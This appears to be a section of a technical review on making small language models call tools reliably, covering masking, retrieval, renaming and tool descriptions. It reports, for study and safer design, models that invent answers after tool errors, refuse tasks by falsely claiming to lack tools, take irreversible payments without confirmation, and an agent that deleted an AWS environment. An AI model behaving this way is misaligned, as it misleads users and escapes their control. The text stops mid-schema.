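Two years earlier, Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Hammer*, had found that a small model specialised in tool calls did much worse when they replaced the names of functions and parameters with random strings, even though the descriptions still contained everything it needed. Their remedy, function masking, makes the same replacement during training. For the example home, a masked tool might look like this:

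```json
{"name": "q7Rk2",
 "description": "Set the target temperature of a room, in degrees Celsius",
 "parameters": {"vX9": "The room",
                "b3T": "The temperature, from 16 to 30"}}
```

The correct call in the training example changes to match:

```json
{"name": "q7Rk2", "arguments": {"vX9": "living_room", "b3T": 19}}
```

The method also randomises default values and moves them into the parameter descriptions. A random name doesn't help identify a tool, so the model has to rely on the description. After training, the model can work with normal names.

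Lin and colleagues compared their models with xLAM, a family trained on the same 60,000 examples without masking. With the same 1.3-billion-parameter starting model, theirs averaged an F1 of 70.9 on five test sets, against 66.8 for xLAM. With a 7-billion-parameter starting model, the averages were 74.9 and 67.7. They also added 7,500 refusal examples, which may explain part of the lead. Lv and colleagues tested the two remedies separately. Rewriting only the tool names and descriptions in the training data cut the loss on their forbidden-tool test from 50.4 points to 14.9.

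Lin and colleagues varied the proportion of examples with masked function names and found that heavy masking slowed learning on the task the model was training for but improved results on a different one. Masking also requires informative descriptions. HomeBench lists most operations by name alone, so masking those names would leave the model with almost no information about what the operations do. A model that depends on full descriptions can't work from the shorter prompts that fine-tuning otherwise allows. Memorizing names therefore suits an appliance whose functions never change, but not a hub that has to work with whatever the family buys next.

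### Reworded requests and added tools

People vary their wording far more often than manufacturers rename tools. In *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025) had a language model reword 200 requests without changing their meaning, then tested nine general-purpose models on the new versions. Accuracy fell by 8% to 19%. Granite3.1-8B fell the most, from 94.5% to 77.0%.

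Most of that drop is weak evidence about the models' abilities, because between 70% and 90% of the errors were argument values that didn't match the answer key. For example, one request for the humidity in "Miami,Florida" was reworded to say "Miami,FL". The models wrote "Miami, FL", but the key accepted only "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL".

Fine-tuning also seems to help with reworded requests. When HomeBench requests were reworded in everyday speech, the untuned Qwen3.5-4B lost 36 points, while the fine-tuned version lost only 8.5, falling from 99.8% to 91.3%. However, GPT-5 had written the training requests in the same styles as these reworded ones, and a real family may talk differently.

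In a second test, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor kept the original requests and added about three related tools to each. When asked for Manchester United's position in the Premier League, a model with this larger set called a tool that returned the whole league table. Granite3.1-8B again lost the most, dropping to 87.0%, and half of its new errors were calls to the wrong function. The other models lost between 1% and 6%. Granite was the only model known to be this small, so its result may reflect its training as much as its size. None of the nine models was a specialist for one application. A specialist could do better or worse, because it would be well trained on its old tools but might keep calling them when a new one fits better.

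### Why refusals are hard to teach

Most requests in tool-calling training data lead to a call, so a model trained on it can learn to call a tool for every request. Lv and colleagues tested cases where a tool the task needed returned a fatal error and no other tool could replace it. The untuned model correctly gave up in 12.2% of these cases. The fine-tuned model almost never did. It treated the error message as an ordinary result and made up an answer. A home assistant that did this would tell the user the door was locked even after the lock returned an error for a jammed bolt.

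After Lv and colleagues added training examples that end in an unrecoverable error and a refusal, the model refused 99.2% of impossible tasks, but it still coped poorly with changed tools. When the training data also included rewritten names and examples of corrected mistakes, the model refused 99.6% of impossible tasks. It lost only 4 to 10 points on three tests with solvable tasks, so it can't have been refusing everything.

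Lin and colleagues made training examples of refusal by deleting the right tool from the list of available tools and changing the correct answer to an empty list. As the proportion of these examples rose, a 1.5-billion-parameter model became better at refusing and worse at calling tools. The best overall result came at about 10%, which they offer only as a starting point because the best proportion depends on the model and the data.

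Stock refusals in the training data can make a fine-tuned model fail to call tools it has. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 20,977 examples, about 15,000 of them from public collections. Several hundred of the public examples contained stock phrases such as "I don't have access to tools that...". On the Berkeley leaderboard, the untuned model made a call for each of 400 simple requests, but the trained model failed to make one for 374 of them. In 255 of these cases, it replied that it had no access to the tool, even though the tool was in its prompt. The trained model still completed 99.4% of the office tasks that resembled its training data, so testing on those tasks alone would not have revealed the problem.

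Kovalenko and Redchych removed the stock refusals and then tried two ways of teaching better ones. The first two columns of results come from the Berkeley leaderboard. The last column shows how often the model paid, cancelled or refunded without asking the user, in 547 tasks with shopping tools it had never trained on.

| Training data | Correct calls | Correct refusals | Irreversible actions without asking |
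|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 88.8% | 7 |
| With stock refusals | 31.4% | 95.8% | 37 |
| Stock refusals removed | 84.8% | 75.0% | 24 |
| Removed, with some tasks lacking the necessary tool | 87.0% | 75.0% | 42 |
| Removed, with near misses | 86.7% | 89.6% | 64 |

Training on tasks without the necessary tool didn't help on the leaderboard, because its impossible requests come with a tool that looks suitable. For example, when asked for an external rate of return, a fine-tuned model called a tool that calculates the internal rate of return. The 1,500 near-miss examples teach models to recognise such mismatches by pairing each request with tools from the same subject area that can't fulfil it. To avoid teaching false refusals, Kovalenko and Redchych kept only requests that the untuned model had declined.

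Both kinds of impossible request occur in the home. A request for air conditioning in a bedroom that has none involves a missing tool. A request to dim a light that can only be switched on or off is a near miss, and Liquid AI's model failed on it both before and after training. Training only on requests with missing tools may not help a model handle near misses.

The unconfirmed actions in the last column are more worrying for anyone who controls locks or servers. Training on near misses brought refusals back to the untuned model's level, but the model took 64 irreversible actions without asking, compared with 7 before any training. Kovalenko and Redchych suspect that learning a sharper choice between calling and declining made the model less likely to ask for confirmation. They also tried labelling irreversible tools in the descriptions and renaming the office tools in a third of the office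 examples, but this reduced the count only from 24 to 19, which could be chance. A good refusal score is therefore not evidence that a model will ask before it unlocks a door.

No version learned to ask which person the user meant when two people had the same name, and one fine-tuned version invited the wrong person to 22 of 45 meetings. "Turn off the light" poses the same problem in a home with two lights, and the training data contained no examples of it.

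Preference training made the model more careful but much worse at completing the shopping tasks. After Kovalenko and Redchych continued training with DPO, the model took 5 irreversible actions without asking, compared with 24 for a model given the same amount of further ordinary training. But the DPO model's completion rate on the shopping tasks was 16.6 points lower.

The swings were larger in smaller models. Fine-tuning without the stock refusals cut Qwen3-1.7B's correct refusals from 81.2% to 35.4%, and adding tasks that lacked the necessary tool raised them only to 43.8%. With the same added tasks, Falcon3-3B went from 6.2 calls per shopping task to 0.01, so it had almost stopped using unfamiliar tools. A fine-tuning recipe therefore can't be safely copied from one model to another.

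### Forgetting, and training again

Fine-tuning can also erode abilities that have nothing to do with tools. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning lowered scores for general abilities by 33.2 points on average. The abilities that declined included following instructions and understanding other languages. A home model fine-tuned on English requests might therefore become worse at understanding a grandparent who speaks Spanish.

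Fine-tuning doesn't always cause that much forgetting. In *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026), Qwen3-8B learned a specialised programming language through a form of LoRA that trained 0.5% of the parameters, and its scores on three general tests fell by at most 2.6 points.

Unlike these two results, Kovalenko and Redchych's concern tool calls, and they suggest that the damage is selective. Without the stock refusals, their fine-tuned Qwen3-4B corrected 157 of the untuned model's errors on single-step leaderboard requests, but it failed 272 requests that the untuned model had got right. Half of those 272 were requests it should have declined. Its accuracy in conversations with several steps rose from 21.9% to 26.6%. Developers checking for damage from training should therefore look at refusals first.

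Some lost abilities come back quickly. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) describes a model that had become poor at calling tools after training on 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics. Training it on 100 examples of tool use, all from mathematics, substantially improved its function calling in general. The model had probably retained the ability and needed only a little training to use it again.

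That is encouraging for the simplest answer to changed tools, which is to train the model again. Liquid AI's training run cost about $1.50, so a small company whose list of servers changes twice a year can afford the computing. Most of the work is writing and checking new examples and repeating every test, including those for refusals and confirmations. A manufacturer can't do that each time a customer adds a device such as a lamp.

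Fine-tuning has to prepare the model for change in advance, and variety in the training homes appears to help. When Masood and colleagues trained Trail on 80 homes, it did as well in the other 20 as a version trained on all 100, though Trail only picks from a list and doesn't write the call itself. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) describes another approach, which leaves the model unchanged and handles interface changes while the system is running. This suits a tool that has only been renamed, but if its brightness scale has changed as well, somebody still has to update the tool's description.

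## Giving the model fewer tools to choose from

Instead of fine-tuning a model, a developer can shorten the list of tools in its prompt. With tool retrieval, the program searches its full collection of tools for each request and shows the model only a few likely candidates. The developer can also permanently remove a tool. Retrieval mainly helps the model get more calls right, while removal limits the damage from wrong calls.

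### Why a long list hurts

A long list of tools slows a model down before it has chosen one. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) reports that the schemas of 120 networking tools took up more than 56,000 tokens with an efficient encoding and more than 166,000 for some models. With that list, Qwen3-MAX, a large cloud model, took over 100 seconds to produce a call. Longer lists also led to more wrong tool choices and malformed calls, and the share of requests that got no call rose from 8% to 19%.

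Similar tools do more harm than sheer length. Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SLCA-GRPO*, trained three small models on tool calls and then enlarged the tool lists in the test, either with random tools or with tools that resembled the right ones. A model succeeded if it scored at least 0.9 on a measure that combines format, tool names and arguments:

| Model | Original list | 20 tools, random | 20 tools, similar | 100 tools, random | 100 tools, similar |
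|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 76.5% | 66.4% | 35.8% | 50.5% | 28.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.1% | 70.3% | 38.6% | 57.8% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.0% | 73.1% | 41.4% | 60.3% | 36.0% |

All three models did worse with a list of 20 similar tools than with a list of 100 random ones. They had been trained on more than 70,000 examples, so training on tool calls doesn't remove the difficulty with similar tools. A house with twelve dimmable lights can therefore be harder to control, even for a fine-tuned model, than you would expect from the number of tools.

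With a long list, the model also has to find the right tool and write its arguments in the same pass. *JTPRO* (2026) compares catalogues of 500 and 1,000 tools and finds that the larger one mainly makes the model worse at choosing the tool. Once the model has the right tool, it still fills in most arguments correctly. *AgentFlux* (2025) gives a model on the user's device one set of added weights for choosing the tool and another for writing its arguments. Retrieval instead uses ordinary software to do most of the searching.

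### Ten tools instead of 443

Caldeira (2026), in *Improve SLM tool calling without post-training*, measured how much a shorter list helps. He collected every function from one part of the Berkeley leaderboard into a single catalogue of 443 tools. He then gave each model the same 200 requests twice, once with all 443 schemas in the prompt and once with about ten that a search had picked out. The program recorded each call without running it. Tool-name accuracy, which ignores the arguments, changed as follows:

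| Model | All 443 tools | Ten retrieved tools |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 2.5% | 84.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 40.0% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 6.0% | 92.0% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 79.0% | 91.0% |

With fewer tools to choose from, the 3-billion-parameter model went from 5 correct choices in 200 to 169, without any training. The 8-billion-parameter model with ten tools beat the 70-billion-parameter model with the full list. When both had ten tools, they were practically level, at 184 and 182 correct choices.

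The models failed in different ways on the full list, whose schemas took up about 60,000 tokens. The two small Llama models usually produced no valid call. Qwen2.5-7B produced readable calls more often, but many of them named the wrong function. The short list took up about 1,400 tokens, and the small Llama models then produced no unreadable calls. Much of their improvement therefore came from having a prompt short enough to handle, rather than from choosing better between similar tools. A home with 140 operations starts from a much shorter list, so shortening it helps less.

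Caldeira, an engineer, ran this test himself and published it on his website. He warns that the scores don't guarantee similar results in real systems. The catalogue also made the search easy, because tool names often share words with the requests. For example, a question about the greatest common divisor calls for the function math.gcd. Caldeira points out that in a company, the tool may be called sync_records while the employee asks somebody to "nudge the KYC file after the refresh".

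The ten retrieved tools were probably also less alike than they would be in a home. They came from a catalogue that runs from arithmetic to grocery prices, so the tenth-closest match to a request may have nothing to do with it. In a home, all ten tools retrieved for "dim the light" may control lights, and similar tools greatly hurt performance in Zhan and colleagues' test.

Caldeira reports that retrieval hardly improved the arguments. This is to be expected, since a shorter list of tools doesn't help a model subtract two degrees from 21. Some of the argument errors may also come from how he built the catalogue. When two functions had the same name but different schemas, he kept only the first, so the answer key may sometimes have contained arguments for the second.

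*Less is More* (Paramanayakam, Karatzas and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar benefit for a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B running on a small computer, an Nvidia Jetson board. The researchers asked the model to plot image captions on a map. With 46 tools in the prompt, it took 30 seconds and chose the wrong tool. With 19, it completed the request in 20 seconds, or 17 when the researchers also halved the space reserved for the prompt.

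Several models then handled 230 requests from each of two collections, with shortlists of three or five matches. On the Berkeley requests, Llama 3.1 8B picked the right tool 93.8% of the time but completed only 44.2% of the requests, so arguments were again the weak point. Mistral-8B completed no more requests than before but took 77% less time, so a shorter list can make a slow device usable even when it doesn't improve the answers.

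### How the search works

A keyword search compares the words of the request with those in each tool's name and description. Rare words count for more, because they distinguish one tool from another. In a simplified version, a word that occurs in n of N descriptions has the weight

**w = ln(N/n)**

Suppose the small company's assistant has grown to 100 tools. "Restart" appears in 2 of the descriptions and "server" in 40, so their weights are ln(100/2) ≈ 3.9 and ln(100/40) ≈ 0.9. For the request "restart the web server", restart_server scores 3.9 + 0.9 = 4.8, while a tool that reads server logs scores 0.9. The program sorts the tools by score and puts the schemas of the top ten in the prompt. BM25, the usual keyword method, also limits how much a repeated word adds to the score and adjusts for description length.

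If the employee types "reboot" instead of "restart", the word no longer matches and restart_server loses most of its score. An embedding search can cope with this. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, produced by a separate small model that gives texts with similar meanings similar numbers. The program calculates one embedding for each tool in advance and one for each request as it arrives, then compares them:

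**similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)**

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products, and the bottom line corrects for the lists' lengths. The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. In an invented example with embeddings of only two numbers, the request is (0.6, 0.8), restart_server is (0.8, 0.6) and list_invoices is (0.96, −0.28). All three have length 1, so the request's similarity to restart_server is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and its similarity to list_invoices is 0.6 × 0.96 − 0.8 × 0.28 ≈ 0.35.

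Real embeddings are much longer, with 768 numbers in Paramanayakam and colleagues' system. Before searching, that system gives the language model the request without any tools and has it describe the tools it would need. These descriptions tend to be worded more like a tool's schema than the user's request is. The program then looks for real tools close to them.

Embedding search may not separate opposite commands for the same device. "Lock the door" and "unlock the door" share a subject and most of their words, so their embeddings are likely to be close. The search may then shortlist both tools and leave the model to choose between them.

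### What the search misses

If the right tool isn't on the shortlist, the model can't make the right call from it. For a request that needs one tool:

**share of correct calls = share with the right tool on the list × accuracy when it is there**

If the search finds the right tool 95% of the time, even a perfect model can make the correct call at most 95% of the time. Retrieval therefore helps only if the shorter list improves the model's accuracy by more than enough to make up for the searches that miss the right tool. A model that is right 90% of the time with the full list would have to be right more than 0.90/0.95 ≈ 94.7% of the time when the short list contains the right tool. For Llama 3.1 8B, which was right 6% of the time with the full list, that threshold is only about 6.3%.

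The fine-tuned Mac assistants in *TinyAgent* had much more to lose, since they already did well with all 16 functions in the prompt. Erdogan and colleagues compared two ways of shortening the list. In their table, recall is the share of the needed tools that the search finds:

| Tools in the prompt | Recall | Prompt length | Success, 1.1 billion | Success, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 100% | 2,762 tokens | 78.89% | 83.09% |
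| The three closest by embedding | 94.9% | 1,674 tokens | 74.88% | 78.50% |
| Those picked by a trained selector | 99.8% | 1,397 tokens | 80.06% | 84.95% |

The embedding search made both models worse because it missed helper tools. A request to invite two people to a meeting matches the calendar tool, but the assistant also has to look up their email addresses, which the request doesn't mention. Needing several tools further lowers the highest success rate the models can reach. If the search finds each of three required tools 94.9% of the time, independently, it finds all three only 0.949³ ≈ 85% of the time.

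The trained selector is a small classifier that reads the request and estimates the probability that the task needs each of the 16 functions. The program gives the model every function above 50%, about four per request. The selector can learn that invitations need email addresses. But it has one output for each function, and according to the survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), such a classifier must be retrained whenever the tools change. An embedding search needs only one new embedding for each new tool.

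When a catalogue is very large, search can miss many of the needed tools, which limits how often the language model can make the right call. The ToolRet test collection contains 43,000 tools, and one of the search models on ToolRet's *Tool-Retrieval benchmark leaderboard* puts only 56.9% of the needed tools in its top ten. Narrowing the choice is much easier in a household, because the registry records which room each device is in. When the user names the kitchen, ordinary code can select the devices listed there without having to estimate which ones are closest in meaning to the request.

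A longer shortlist is less likely to leave out the right tool, but models choose less accurately from it. In *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026), lists of 100 nearly always contain a suitable tool, yet language models are 10 to 16 points less accurate with them than with lists of 10. Some systems return to the full list when the search looks unreliable. Paramanayakam and colleagues' system does so when the average similarity is below 0.5 or a call fails. Without such a fallback, a model whose shortlist lacks the right tool has only similar tools and can't fulfil the request, a situation small models often handle badly. For example, a model that needs restart_server but has only stop_server on its list may well call stop_server.

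When a task has several steps, retrieving a subset of the tools can even work worse than giving the model all of them. In *ToolChoiceConfusion*, Babu and Iyer (2026) tested four commercial cloud models on 102 simulated office tasks with 100 tools. The models completed 83% of the tasks with every tool in the prompt, 72% with only the ten best keyword matches and 61% with only the best five.

Babu and Iyer's method completed 99% of tasks. A developer writes down what information each tool requires and what it produces, and a program works out the shortest sequence of tools from the current state to the goal. The program then shows the model only the next tool. For instance, the calendar tool needs an identifier to move a dentist's appointment, so the model first gets only the search tool that supplies it. The weakest model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, improved from 48% to 94%.

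With a single tool on the list, the model has no choice to make, so the 99% is largely due to the planning program. The test also supplied the goal and the tool records in a form the program could use, whereas a household request such as "good night" doesn't state the goal in that form. Writing the records may still be worthwhile for a few dangerous tools. The small company could hide restart_server until another tool has confirmed that the second web server is running. If the recorded state is wrong, the same rule hides a restart that the company needs, which is why Babu and Iyer suggest adding fallback tools when the program is uncertain.

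### Training a small model to run the search

The model can also guide the search for tools. In *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* (2026), Zhou, Magesh and colleagues at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to do this. The model first splits a request into steps, so "Restart web-2 and email Anna" becomes "restart a server" and "send an email". BM25 then finds up to 15 candidate tools for each step, and the model picks one.

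Training began with worked examples written by Llama-4-Maverick, a Meta model with 402 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning followed, in which the model tries each task 16 times and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. For the choice of tool, the score is 1 if the model picks exactly the right tool and 0 otherwise. The score for a plan depends on what the search finds with it. If n of the plan's s steps each find a different needed tool, the task needs N tools, and r₁ to rₙ are the positions of those tools in the search results, then

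**precision = n/s**

**recall = (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/rₙ)/N**

The score is the F1 of precision and recall. Suppose a task needs two tools and the plan has three steps. The first step finds one needed tool in first place, the second finds the other in fourth place, and the third finds neither. Precision is 2/3, recall is (1 + 1/4)/2 = 0.625, and the score is about 0.65. The model can raise the score by dropping the third step or by rewording the second so that its tool ranks higher.

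Zhou and colleagues trained on one collection, ToolBench G3, and tested on that and four others. A request counts as a success only if the model selects all the right tools and no others. For Llama-4-Maverick, the table gives the best result from the ways of prompting it that they tried:

| Test collection | Tools to search | Trained Qwen3-8B | Llama-4-Maverick, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench G3 | 1,419 | 41.5% | 30.6% |
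| ToolBench G2 | 11,474 | 25.8% | 20.8% |
| Gorilla | 43 to 907 | 29.9% | 16.0% |
| CRAFT | 180 to 525 | 69.0% | 47.9% |
| TaskBench | 23 to 40 | 72.8% | 80.6% |

Even the 1.7-billion-parameter model beat Llama-4-Maverick on ToolBench G3, with 37.6%. The small models' results are meaningful, particularly on Gorilla and CRAFT, whose tools were new to them. But Llama-4-Maverick dates from April 2025 and wasn't trained for the task, so the comparison doesn't show that small models select tools better than the large models of late 2026. Most of the 8-billion-parameter model's gain came from the worked examples, which alone raised its score from 20.5% to 36.2%. Reinforcement learning added another 5.3 points.

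The large model scored higher on TaskBench, the collection whose tool lists are closest in length to those of a small home. However, TaskBench has only 103 requests, and the large model led by eight. The method also assumes that no step needs the result of another, so it does not cover a meeting invitation that needs an email address from an earlier step.

The best model failed to choose the right tools for more than half of the ToolBench requests, and choosing tools is only the first part of making a call. Zhou and colleagues write that the models are "not validated for deployment in agents that execute consequential actions", which would include restarting a database server.

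### Taking a tool away for good

Retrieval selects tools separately for each request, so a tool left out of one request may be offered for the next. If the company's assistant has a tool called delete_backup, a keyword search could shortlist it whenever somebody asks whether last night's backup worked. If the developer removes the tool, no request can trigger it, whatever the wording.

Developers have to remove a tool from the program as well as the prompt, because models sometimes call tools that aren't on their list, and a fine-tuned model may reproduce a tool name from its training data. If delete_backup is missing from the prompt but the program still accepts the name, a call to it will run. The developer has to delete the function or make the program reject calls to it, and also withdraw the permission to delete backups from the account the program uses. Kiro could delete and recreate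 an AWS environment because it had a human operator's permissions.

The same reasoning favours narrow tools over general ones. In its book on secure and reliable systems, Google advises developers to avoid open-ended interactive interfaces and to build small functions instead, each with only the permissions it needs. A command line is the clearest example of an open-ended interface, since it accepts any text as a command. For the company with two web servers and a database server, the choices look like this:

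| What the model can call | The worst a wrong call can do | What the employee can't do through the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A general command line | Anything the account may do, such as deleting the database | Nothing the account allows |
| restart_server for all three machines | Restart the database server and take down the site | Anything except restart a server |
| restart_server for web-1 and web-2 | Restart the only working web server | Restart the database server |
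| restart_web_server_2 | Restart web-2 when it was the only one working | Restart any other machine |

The tool restart_web_server_2 needs no arguments, so the model can't misspell a server name or invent one. But if the company also adds restart_web_server_1, the model again has to choose between two machines, and a wrong choice is now a misrouted call instead of a wrong-argument call. Most of the protection comes from leaving out db-1, which the developer can also do by deleting that name from the permitted values of restart_server. With 200 servers, a single tool with a short list of permitted servers is the better design, because 200 separate restart tools would be near-duplicates of the kind that hurt performance so much in Zhan and colleagues' test.

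If db-1 freezes at night and the only person awake can act only through the assistant, that person can't restart it if the company has removed that option. In a home, removing the unlock command is a sensible precaution for most families, but it takes away one of the most useful functions for someone who can't easily get to the door. The model also has to refuse requests for the removed function, and a small model may fail to do so. If it is asked to restart db-1 but its list includes only the web servers, it may restart one of those instead. The safest tools to remove are therefore those for which no remaining tool is a dangerous substitute.

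Narrow tools also need updating when the system changes, because each one has a fact about the system built into its name. If the company turns the web-2 machine into a second database server and nobody changes the tool, restart_web_server_2 will restart a database.

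## Naming and describing tools so that a small model understands them

A short list of tools helps only if the model calls one of them. Two of Masood and colleagues' models failed to lock the front door because they invented tool names such as `lock(front_door)`.

*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "schema misalignment" for cases where a model has a suitable tool in its prompt but calls a plausible one that doesn't exist. This probably happens because the invented name is closer to names in the model's training data. Instead of fine-tuning the model to learn the supplied names, Lee and colleagues change the names to suit the model.

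Small models seem to depend heavily on tool names. On RoTBench, a test with 105 requests, Llama 3.1 8B picked the right tool 58.1% of the time. Its score fell to 31.9% when the names were reversed or replaced by meaningless characters and the descriptions stayed the same. It scored 48.6% when real names were swapped between tools. Because the swapped names were misleading, the model must have used the descriptions to find many of the right tools. Function masking trains a model to use descriptions more.

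### How PA-Tool picks a name

Lee and colleagues' method, PA-Tool, requires no training. It handles each tool in three steps:

1. It gives the model the tool's description without the name and asks for a suitable name 32 times, with some randomness so that the answers vary.
2. For each sampled name, it counts how many of the other samples have nearly the same spelling.
3. It keeps the name with the most such neighbours. If two names tie, it takes the one closer to the name the model writes when it always chooses the most probable token.

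The spelling comparison uses edit distance d, the number of single characters that somebody would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one name into the other. Two names are neighbours if their distance is no more than a threshold τ, which grows with the longest name in the sample:

**τ = 0.2 × length of the longest name**

**peakedness of sᵢ = number of other samples sⱼ with d(sᵢ, sⱼ) ≤ τ**

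Suppose a manufacturer has called its heating tool `hvac_sp_wr`, with the description "Set the target temperature of a room". In this invented example, the model suggests seven names instead of 32:

| Name | Times sampled | Neighbours of each copy |
|---|---|---|
| `thermostat_control` | 3 | 2 |
| `set_room_temp` | 1 | 3 |
| `set_zone_temp` | 1 | 2 |
| `set_home_temp` | 1 | 2 |
| `set_room_heat` | 1 | 1 |

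The longest name has 18 characters, so τ = 0.2 × 18 = 3.6. Replacing three letters turns `set_room_temp` into any of the three names below it, so it has three neighbours. The model generated `thermostat_control` three times, more than any other name, but each copy has only the other two as neighbours. PA-Tool therefore picks `set_room_temp`. The program shows the model this name and translates it back to `hvac_sp_wr` before running a call, so the manufacturer's software does not have to change.

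Parameter names go through the same steps. Renaming a whole collection of tools took 8 to 16 seconds on a data-centre graphics card, and a developer has to do it only once per model.

Peakedness measures how similar a model's outputs are when it is given the same prompt repeatedly. The idea comes from research on whether a model has already seen a test in training, since a model that has seen a text many times tends to produce nearly the same output each time it is asked for that text. To check this, Lee and colleagues trained four models repeatedly on a set of tool schemas, and peakedness rose as training went on.

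Edit distance measures spelling, though, and a small change in spelling can reverse a command. `lock_door` and `unlock_door` differ by two letters, so this formula rates them as similar. Lee and colleagues suggest that a person review the new names before anyone uses them where safety matters.

### What renaming gains and where it fails

To see which errors renaming prevents, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini sort Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers on MetaTool, a larger test of choosing tools. With the tools renamed, invented tool names fell by 80%, choices of a similar but wrong tool by 24%, and choices of an unrelated tool by 18.8%.

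The effect on accuracy varied by model and task:

| Model | Task | Original names | PA-Tool names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Recognise that no tool fits | 43.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Choose several tools | 78.7% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Choose a tool on RoTBench | 58.1% | 68.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Identify the tool's parameters on RoTBench | 17.1% | 18.1% |
| Ministral-8B | Choose a tool on RoTBench, later in a conversation | 51.4% | 51.4% |
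| Qwen2.5-3B | Choose several tools | 75.1% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Choose a tool for a particular kind of user | 73.2% | 69.8% |

The first row matters most for homes, because a model that fails to detect when no tool fits may act on the wrong device. PA-Tool's formula doesn't account for the whole gain in that row, since keeping the most frequent of the 32 names instead raised the same score to 65.7%.

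People can also choose good names. Two researchers with software experience renamed the MetaTool tools by hand. With Llama 3.1 8B, their names scored within three points of PA-Tool's on all four tasks, but with Llama 3.2 3B they scored five to eight points lower. A person can name the nine operations of the example home in a few minutes.

Renaming did little for parameters, where the rise from 17.1% to 18.1% is one extra request out of 105. It also helped less in long tasks. In τ-Bench, a simulated shop where the model serves customers over several turns, Llama 3.1 8B's schema misalignment errors fell 15%, from 115 to 98, and the share of tasks it completed rose from 9.7% to 11.1%.

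### Renaming against fine-tuning

Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 MetaTool examples, and then on about 5,000. They tested each version with the original names and with PA-Tool's. The first four columns of results come from MetaTool requests held back from training, and the last from RoTBench, whose tools the training data didn't cover:

| Version | Similar tools | Kind of user | No tool fits | Several tools | Unseen tools |
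|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 65.2% | 71.1% | 55.1% | 79.8% | 58.1% |
| Untuned, renamed | 72.7% | 75.9% | 67.2% | 89.9% | 68.6% |
| 2,500 examples | 71.2% | 77.6% | 57.1% | 82.8% | 61.0% |
| 2,500 examples, renamed | 72.7% | 80.8% | 57.1% | 89.9% | 65.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 80.3% | 58.1% | 81.8% | 59.1% |
| 5,000 examples, renamed | 73.2% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 86.9% | 61.9% |

Renaming the tools without training the model beat both rounds of training at recognising when no tool fits and at choosing several tools. Training and renaming together did best at choosing a tool for a particular kind of user.

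The drop from 61.0% to 59.1% on unseen tools is too small to show any effect of doubling the data, though Lee and colleagues take it as a sign that more training on one set of tools makes a model worse with others. The test had 105 requests, so the drop is from 64 correct answers to 62, and a score of 61% on a test this small has a margin of error of about nine points either way. Renaming led to 72 correct answers, compared with 64 after the first round of training, a difference that is suggestive but still small.

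The difference on requests that no tool fits is better evidence. The percentages imply a test of about 198 requests, of which the untuned model with renamed tools got 133 right and the model trained on 2,500 examples got 113. Renaming the tools for the trained model didn't improve its score, so training seems to have cancelled the benefit of renaming. Qwen2.5-3B, however, did best on the same task with both training and renamed tools.

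Renaming tools takes seconds, so it makes sense to try it first and then measure what fine-tuning adds. But these results don't show that a developer should rename tools instead of fine-tuning for one application. The models only had to choose tools, whereas a home assistant also has to fill in temperatures and brightness levels. In familiar homes, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Masood and colleagues' model by 40 points.

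### What a description should state

A tool's description can give a model details that even a clear name can't, such as whether a temperature is in Celsius and when not to call the tool. Its wording can also change the model's behaviour considerably. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), three descriptions of the same tool led Qwen3-8B to call it in 81%, 96% and 92% of tasks about graphs. For the larger Phi-4, the figures were 45%, 92% and 77%.

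Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends describing a tool as you would to a new colleague, including what you would normally take for granted. For a device, that means stating the tool's purpose, when not to use it, the unit and range of each value, and how the tool differs from the one most like it. The manufacturer's heating tool states almost none of this:

```json
{
  "name": "hvac_sp_wr",
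  "description": "Writes setpoint",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "zone": {"type": "string"},
      "val": {"type": "number"}
    },
    "required": ["zone", "val"]
  }
}
```

A model reading this could write 2 for "two degrees warmer", or 70 if it assumed Fahrenheit. A better version would be:

```json
{
  "name": "set_room_temp",
  "description": "Set a room's heating to a stated temperature. For 'warmer' or 'two degrees cooler', use change_room_temp. Does not control air conditioning",
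  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "room": {"type": "string", "enum": ["living_room"]},
      "target_celsius": {
        "type": "integer", "minimum": 16, "maximum": 30,
        "description": "The new target, not the number of degrees to add"
      }
    },
    "required": ["room", "target_celsius"]
  }
}
```

According to the description, the model should use a second tool, `change_room_temp`, for relative requests. That tool takes the number of degrees to change by, and ordinary code does the arithmetic. The unit is now part of the parameter's name, so the model writes it just before the value. Anthropic similarly recommends naming a parameter `user_id` rather than `user`.

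A careless restart tool can do more damage:

```json
{
  "name": "restart",
  "description": "Restarts the target",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {"target": {"type": "string"}},
    "required": ["target"]
  }
}
```

The "target" could be a program, a machine or the whole website. The rewritten schema settles that and leaves out the database server:

```json
{
  "name": "restart_server",
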